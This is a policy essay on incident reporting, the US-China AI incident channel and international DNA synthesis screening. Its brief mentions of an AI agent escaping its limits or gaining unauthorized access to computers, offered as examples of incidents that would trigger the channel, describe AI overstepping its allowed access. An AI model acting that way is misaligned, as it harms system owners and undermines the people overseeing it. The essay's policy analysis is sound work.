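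A technician who reports a leak may lose her job, or her laboratory may lose a customer. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. A shared reporting system would need similar protection for laboratory staff, contractors and employees of DNA providers. It should also protect organizations from penalties for honest mistakes that they report promptly. The protection should not cover deliberate misconduct or concealment, and an organization that hides an incident should face a heavier penalty than one that reports it.

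This can let careless companies escape punishment by confessing. The aviation rules limit the problem because a regulator can still act on evidence it finds independently. A regulator can also require a laboratory to fix a fault without fining it. Some injustice will remain, and people harmed in an accident should keep their right to sue.

Governments have their own reasons to conceal incidents. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. A reporting form would not have prevented this concealment, because the facility belonged to an illegal weapons program. A shared report can improve the flow of information about civilian accidents between states that broadly want it, but it is not a tool for detecting states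 that violate weapons bans.

Milder forms of secrecy are also common. In the Medicare case, a senior official planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. A short silence is sensible while engineers fix a vulnerability, but an open-ended one mainly protects reputations.

Reports can also help attackers, because an account of how a dangerous order passed a screener, or how an agent escaped its limits, might let someone repeat it. Software companies handle this by telling the maker of a faulty product first and publishing after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days. Lehane compared the norms he wants for AI incidents to those for software vulnerabilities. The comparison works for AI models and screening software, which developers can update, but less well for an old benchtop synthesizer that nobody can update or a biological method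 that no repair will undo.

Each shared report should have two versions. The restricted version would go to regulators and to companies that can fix the problem, with the most hazardous details removed for anyone who does not need them. The public summary would give the date, the country, the type of failure, the harm and whether the danger has passed. An official with no stake in the incident should decide what to withhold and be required to review that decision after a fixed period. Even a regulator in a friendly country might leak a restricted report, so states would probably begin with brief notices and share more as they gained confidence.

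### The US-China incident channel

The hardest test of this approach is whether rivals will use it. On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States announced that it and China would establish a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) described the two countries' wording as nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where China wrote "AI".

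Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that went badly, at talks in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Later that year, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries with its ability to break into computer systems.

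InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the September announcement did not specify when the US-China channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

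The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. The leak in D would meet neither test unless the technician became ill, and it might not meet either one even then.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise it would have little to pass on. The United States has state laws with narrow definitions but no comprehensive federal reporting law for frontier AI, so a federal official on duty might learn about an incident from the news.

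The United States and China have made little progress since September. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

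Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel. The two leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

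The channel may exist in some form that neither government has described, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it. Neither government has said whether it would cover an AI system's part in a laboratory accident. They could start with a small step, such as naming duty officers and exchanging a test message about an invented incident. This would show whether someone answers, and they could do it before agreeing on a threshold.

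## Getting states to adopt common rules and keep them

States that want common safeguards have four main ways to get other states to adopt them. They can restrict what their own researchers buy, write international standards and accept each other's tests, negotiate an agreement among the few countries where most DNA providers are based, or work through the Biological Weapons Convention. Most of the experience so far is with DNA screening, but the same choices will arise for cloud laboratories and incident reporting.

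| Instrument | Reach | Speed | Enforceability | Legitimacy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules in a large market | Suppliers that want those buyers | One or two years | Strong, because suppliers can lose customers | Low; one state writes the rules |
| ISO standards with mutual recognition | Any country whose laws or buyers adopt them | Several years | None without a law or contract | Fairly high; many national bodies negotiate |
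| Agreement among the main producing states | About 69% of gene-length providers if the US, EU and China join | Perhaps two or three years | Through national laws and loss of benefits | Moderate; other states have no seat |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly every state | Review conferences about every five years | Binding in general terms, with no inspectorate | High |

The quickest instruments involve the fewest governments, which makes them the easiest for everyone else to reject.

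### Market access

American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad. Using a market-research company's figures, Hopkins estimates that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and that an American rule, including its effect on foreign suppliers, might reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

That estimate is probably too high for NSTM-6, the policy the United States adopted in November. It is based on a rule for the whole American market, but NSTM-6 binds only recipients of federal life-science money. Drug companies are among the largest buyers, and they make many of their purchases without federal grants. If American buyers made 35% of purchases and federal money paid for half of those, the policy would directly cover 17.5% of the world market.

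The indirect effect could be larger. Hopkins cites the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way European rules spread when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run separate product lines. In DNA synthesis, market access will probably spread sequence screening further than customer screening. Once a provider has installed sequence-screening software, running it on every order costs little, but customer checks take staff time for each new customer, so a provider can save money by limiting them to American grantees.

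The German provider's purchase of a better screening tool to serve US-funded customers is consistent with this, but IFP does not say whether the provider also checks its other customers more carefully. Regulators could find out after October 2027 by comparing how foreign suppliers on the American list treat customers inside and outside the United States.

Hopkins also recommends tax incentives and export credits for American screening companies, citing as a model the American drug-testing firms that gained an early lead because of strict domestic standards. These incentives may help win votes in Congress, but they also give other governments a reason to see the rule as industrial policy and to favor their own companies in response.

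### Standards and trade agreements

World Trade Organization members must generally notify each other of new technical requirements that could affect trade, and use international standards where suitable ones exist. Trading partners will therefore find it harder to call an American or European screening rule protectionist if it follows the international standard ISO 20688-2.

Hopkins suggests writing mutual recognition of screening certificates into trade agreements, and names the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework as possible venues. Both date from the Biden administration, and neither includes China. A separate agreement on DNA screening may be easier to reach because it would not depend on a wider trade negotiation.

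### An agreement among the main producers

If 90% of the providers in the United States, the EU and China complied with an agreement, coverage would be about 62%. To reach IFP's goal of 80%, roughly 58% of the providers in the rest of the world would also have to comply. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore would be sensible early members.

States could agree on common rules without a treaty. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which issues recommendations against money laundering. These recommendations are not legally binding, but members examine each other's laws and enforcement, and the organization publishes the results. Banks treat countries on its public lists of countries with weak controls as riskier, which gives governments a strong reason to improve.

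Members of a DNA screening group could examine one another's compliance, as in the banking model, but public lists of countries with weak screening would show people where to place a dangerous order. The group could first share its findings privately with members and publish them only if a government refused to act. Poorer countries also have reason to distrust the banking model, because they often have little say in the rules and fewer resources to meet them.

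### The Biological Weapons Convention as a forum

Because nearly every state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, it is the best place to establish that screening is part of a state's responsibilities. Alexanian and colleagues recommend that member states recognize screening as consistent with their obligations, set up an initiative that includes people from outside government to develop best practices, and align their domestic and international controls on synthetic DNA.

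These ideas depend on a difficult negotiation. A working group has been discussing how to strengthen the Convention since 2023, and it decides by consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly supported the draft report at the meeting of August 17 to 21, although Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. Delegates still disagreed about the role of consensus in any new bodies, the funding of international assistance, and whether verification measures could be legally binding.

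By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to the support unit's count reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But they agreed to each passage on the assumption that members would later accept the whole report, so one unresolved dispute could undo the agreement on the rest.

Members of the BWC Working Group are unlikely to agree soon on screening requirements for DNA providers, because they have not easily agreed even on how to mention voluntary guidelines. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) welcomed the Tianjin guidelines, which Chinese and American institutions wrote together, as a useful model. In August the United States proposed deleting the reference. Iran wanted the group only to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than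 "acknowledge".

The negotiations on scientific advice have gone better. Delegates provisionally agreed that a review group would report every year, with a five-year compilation for each review conference. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects, and one on synthetic DNA could carry out part of what Alexanian and colleagues propose.

Verification with AI is a more distant prospect. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged members to use the political opening rather than focus on the proposal's details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members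 collect, compare and interpret information but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

Software might, for example, compare a country's declarations with its scientific publications and trade records. It could find inconsistencies for people to investigate, but it would have little to compare if a government withheld the records. CBW Events' accounts of the August session mention no such American plan. According to those accounts, the United States raised questions about "legally-binding" language. States should not delay other safeguards while they wait for such software.

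The working group's last session is scheduled for December 7 to 11, 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Its chair has warned that some decisions may have to take effect at that conference, because the following one is not until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, said the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

States can still use the Convention to publicize work they do outside it. The October 2025 draft proposed a review of members' annual declarations and a platform for voluntary transparency measures. Members could use either to report their screening laws, the number of providers covered and overall test results. If the negotiations fail, states could publish the same information themselves.

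### The case for US-China cooperation

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation between rivals. "Contingent" cooperation, such as arms control, works only if both sides act together, because a country that limits its weapons while its rival cheats ends up weaker. In "demonstrated" cooperation, each country does something it already has reason to do and gives the other evidence that it has done so. DNA screening is a good candidate for demonstrated cooperation because checking commercial orders does not weaken a country's military.

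The earlier formula for repeated orders gives a rough idea of the incentives. Suppose screening is 90% effective, half the people who are refused give up, and no other country screens.

| Who screens | Coverage | Chance that a person never obtains the DNA |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 25% | 13% |
| China only | 33% | 17% |
| Both | 58% | 35% |

American screening adds 13 percentage points if China does not screen and 18 if it does. Both countries therefore gain by acting alone, and each gains more once the other has acted. The calculation assumes that people choose providers at random. But screening laws are public, so people could turn to the country without one, which would reduce the benefit of acting alone.

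ChinaTalk also gives domestic reasons for China to act. The country's leaders do not want another pandemic to start there, and some sections of the Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening requirement. China already verifies the identity of most of its population, which would make it easier to confirm who a Chinese customer is. This would help less with foreign customers and would not show whether any customer had a legitimate use for the DNA.

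### Trade restrictions and hidden enforcement

American trade policy could reduce the commercial benefit Chinese companies get from screening. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, restricts federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients from using equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". According to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), the government is due to publish its first list of these companies by December 18, 2026. The Act also draws on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, to which the Pentagon added BGI's genomics arm in 2022.

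A Chinese provider could meet every American screening requirement and still lose its federally funded customers. The United States may have good reasons to restrict a company, such as protecting genetic data, but it cannot offer market access as an incentive to a company it excludes.

The incentive will not disappear at once. If agencies use all the time available, the prohibitions will start in mid to late 2028, with exemptions for existing arrangements until about 2033. American drug companies also depend heavily on Chinese contractors. In a 2024 survey of 124 biopharmaceutical companies, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese or Chinese-owned manufacturer. This suggests that the two industries would separate slowly, although the survey did not measure DNA purchases.

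The restrictions can also be unpredictable, according to Legal 500. The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contractor for drug companies, to its list in June 2026. A court issued a preliminary injunction in August, and the government removed the company in November but kept the right to list it again. Chinese companies will be less willing to invest in American certification if they cannot predict whether they can use it.

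The United States could separate the assessment of a provider's screening from the decision on whether federal agencies may buy from it. A testing body could then assess a Chinese provider that those agencies are barred from using, and the result would still be useful to customers in Europe, Asia and Africa. China could do the same for American companies that it restricts.

Checking that a country enforces its rules is harder than checking that it has adopted them. A foreign government can read China's laws but cannot see whether inspectors visit small providers or officials make exceptions for favored laboratories. Secret test purchases would give good evidence, but each country might treat the other's as espionage. Hopkins adds that mistrust can block the exchange of information about suspicious customers.

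Open tests with hidden answers would be less provocative. An independent organization such as IBBIS could send the same sequences to participating providers in both countries and publish only national totals. For instance, it could report that 55 of 60 Chinese providers took the test and 50 passed, without naming any of them. This would preserve some of the uncertainty that IFP considers valuable. The two countries would eventually need audits too, because the tests would provide little evidence about customer checks or how companies handle real orders.

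Neither form of testing could detect a state weapons program that made its own DNA. ChinaTalk's argument is strongest for commercial orders, and the two governments should not treat screening as a measure of whether they trust each other's militaries.

### What screening is worth

Alongside the British estimate of £3.50 in avoided losses for every £1 spent, IFP reports a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. If both figures use the same accounting, screening would cost about £60 million a year and avoid about £210 million in losses.

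Most of that benefit comes from preventing a pandemic that may never happen. In simplified form, the expected yearly benefit is *p* × *r* × *D*, where *p* is the chance in a given year that someone would cause a pandemic with synthetic DNA, *r* is the share of those pandemics that screening would prevent, and *D* is the damage one such pandemic would cause.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a pandemic would cost Britain £1 trillion and that screening would prevent half of them. The results would be:

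| Yearly chance without screening | Expected yearly benefit | Return on each £1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,400 | about £210 million | £3.50 |
| 1 in 8,300 | about £60 million | £1.00 |
| 1 in 24,000 | about £21 million | £0.35 |

IFP knows of no biological weapon made with synthetic DNA, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. If the true probability is a tenth of what the British estimate implies, screening costs more than it saves. But the policy would still break even if its benefits were 3.5 times smaller than estimated, which is a reasonable margin for a small insurance cost.

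RAND Europe's 2026 cost-benefit analysis for the EU reached a similar conclusion. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, both studies found that the likely harm from inaction substantially exceeds the cost of screening. The two studies have separate authors, but the article is not independent of the EU study, because Sana Zakaria was the first author of both.

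*r* also depends on what other countries do. A British mandate cannot stop a provider in another country from filling an order, so the return should rise as more states join. A cost-benefit study for a group of states should therefore estimate the return at several levels of participation and several values of *p*.

### A staged approach or one minimum for everyone

Some countries may be unable to pay their share even if the worldwide benefits exceed the costs. In a poor country with a few small providers, the government may reasonably put ordinary disease control first.

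*Compounding asymmetries* proposes introducing requirements in stages. Providers would start by comparing orders with a recognized database, making simple identity checks, keeping records and appointing someone to handle suspicious orders. They would later add stronger customer checks, regular testing and tools that recognize dangerous functions. Penalties would come only after providers could realistically comply. The article also suggests measuring progress, for example by the share of providers with a written procedure or a named biosecurity contact.

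The main objection to low entry requirements is that they create weak points that people could exploit. The requirements could also become permanent, because a provider with a basic certificate might see no reason to improve. A uniform minimum avoids this problem and treats all companies equally.

Whether a strict minimum or a staged approach works better depends on how many providers each brings in. Suppose a region has 100 providers. A strict minimum attracts 30 of them, which screen with 90% effectiveness, while a staged approach that starts with easier requirements attracts 70, which screen with 60% effectiveness. A randomly chosen provider would stop a dangerous order 27% of the time under the strict minimum and 42% of the time under the staged approach. The staged approach would remain ahead as long as its basic checks were more than about 39% effective.

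These numbers are invented, and *Compounding asymmetries* was written partly by staff of IBBIS and SecureDNA, which would benefit from wider adoption of their free tools. Still, the argument for starting with basic checks is strong where most providers do nothing. States could combine the two approaches by setting one modest minimum for all providers, with fixed dates for raising it. Until a provider reached the higher level, it would have to refer orders for sequences of concern to a provider that had.

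Free tools will not be enough in countries where no authority is ready to receive a provider's report. *Compounding asymmetries* recommends pilot projects in which governments and companies find out what basic screening requires locally. A pilot should therefore pay for a government contact point as well as software.

### Who pays for tools and upkeep

An article in Hindustan Times proposes that India provide screening support as a public service, as it did with digital identity and payments. The service would help small suppliers and laboratories, in India and abroad, install open-source tools and deal with flagged orders. A separate body would test whether the screening worked. Suppliers' accreditation would expire, and buyers could check whether it was still valid.

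The article is right to focus on upkeep. SecureDNA and IBBIS already provide free software, but someone has to connect it to the ordering system, assess flagged orders and keep records for auditors. India has experience running cheap digital services on a large scale, and its biotechnology companies would benefit from foreign recognition.

Foreign recognition is also the biggest obstacle. A payment system can work with one national regulator's approval, but a screening certificate has little use unless foreign buyers and governments accept it. The article acknowledges that India's rules have gaps and suggests starting with publicly funded research there. Foreign companies might also hesitate to send confidential designs to a service run by another government, so the service should use encryption or let providers run the software on their own computers.

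India could not be expected to pay for a safety system for the whole world. Philanthropic donors can finance pilots, but the system needs income that doesn't depend on grants being renewed. A small levy on DNA sales would be steadier. *Compounding asymmetries* cites a market estimate of $5.95 billion for 2026, so a 0.1% levy would raise about $6 million a year and add 15 cents to a $150 order. Governments would have to agree on who collects the money, and the levy should exempt the smallest providers.

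The trust fund under discussion at the Biological Weapons Convention is another possibility, but members disagree about who may contribute. The Netherlands wants the EU to be able to donate, while the United States has objected to money from sources other than member states. India noted that the fund was originally going to use members' compulsory contributions, and that negotiators had since moved to voluntary ones.

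Common rules would also be more acceptable if they came with tools, training and a right to challenge refusals. Many importing countries resent export controls that deny them biological materials and equipment, and this has divided the Convention's members for decades. These countries might see compulsory screening as another barrier.

### A plan for three years

A group could start in early 2027 with the United States, the EU, Britain and a few Asian countries. NIST still has to write its standards, and Hopkins expects the EU to adopt its Biotech Act in 2027. Aligning the American and EU systems now would be cheaper than changing them after companies have built software around each one.

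| Period | What to do | Who does it | How others can see it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Agree on a core list of undisputed sequences, basic customer checks, a record-keeping period and national contact points | Regulators and standards bodies, with advice from providers | Published text; contact points answer test messages | Talks stall over disputed sequences; messages go unanswered |
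| Months 7–12 | Test the same screeners in several countries; start pilots in poorer countries; adopt a short incident form | Testing laboratories, health and AI agencies, donors | Shared test results; pilot budgets and staff | Large unexplained differences in results; no money for a second year |
| Year 2 | Make screening binding for public and private buyers; accept each other's screener tests; register cloud laboratories | Legislatures and regulators | Laws in force; numbers of registered companies | Fewer than half the members have binding rules; companies still have to repeat the same tests |
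| Year 3 | Audit providers with test orders; examine each other's enforcement; raise the minimum | Independent auditors and teams from other member states | Detailed results for members, totals for the public | Orders that deserve refusal go through; honest customers in poorer countries face frequent refusals |

The group should begin with sequences that everyone agrees are dangerous, because it can test screeners on them without settling every scientific argument. It should also set up contact points early, since they cost little and states will need them for both suspicious orders and incidents. Audits should come later because they would be unfair before providers know the rules. A state that already has a law should not wait for the others before enforcing it.

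Members should invite China to join the tests in the first year, even if the two sides are not ready to accept each other's certificates. Its participation would show whether open testing works between rivals. If China declined, the members could still cooperate, but to reach 80% coverage they would depend on Chinese providers screening voluntarily.

The group could aim for 60% coverage by the end of the second year and 80% by the end of the third, which would match IFP's goal for 2030. It should count only providers with evidence that their screening works, because counting signed promises would overstate progress. It should also look more closely at any country that reports no suspicious orders for a year, since that country might have few providers or its companies might not be checking.

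Members need a way to respond when one of them stops enforcing the rules. They could give that member three months to fix the problem, then stop accepting its certificates and require extra checks on DNA from its providers. The response should be automatic enough that governments cannot easily excuse an ally.

To survive a change of government in Washington or a cut in NIST's funding, the group should also have at least two members that can run the common tests, and should require a year's notice from any country that leaves. A European laboratory could then keep testing the screeners that American suppliers use.
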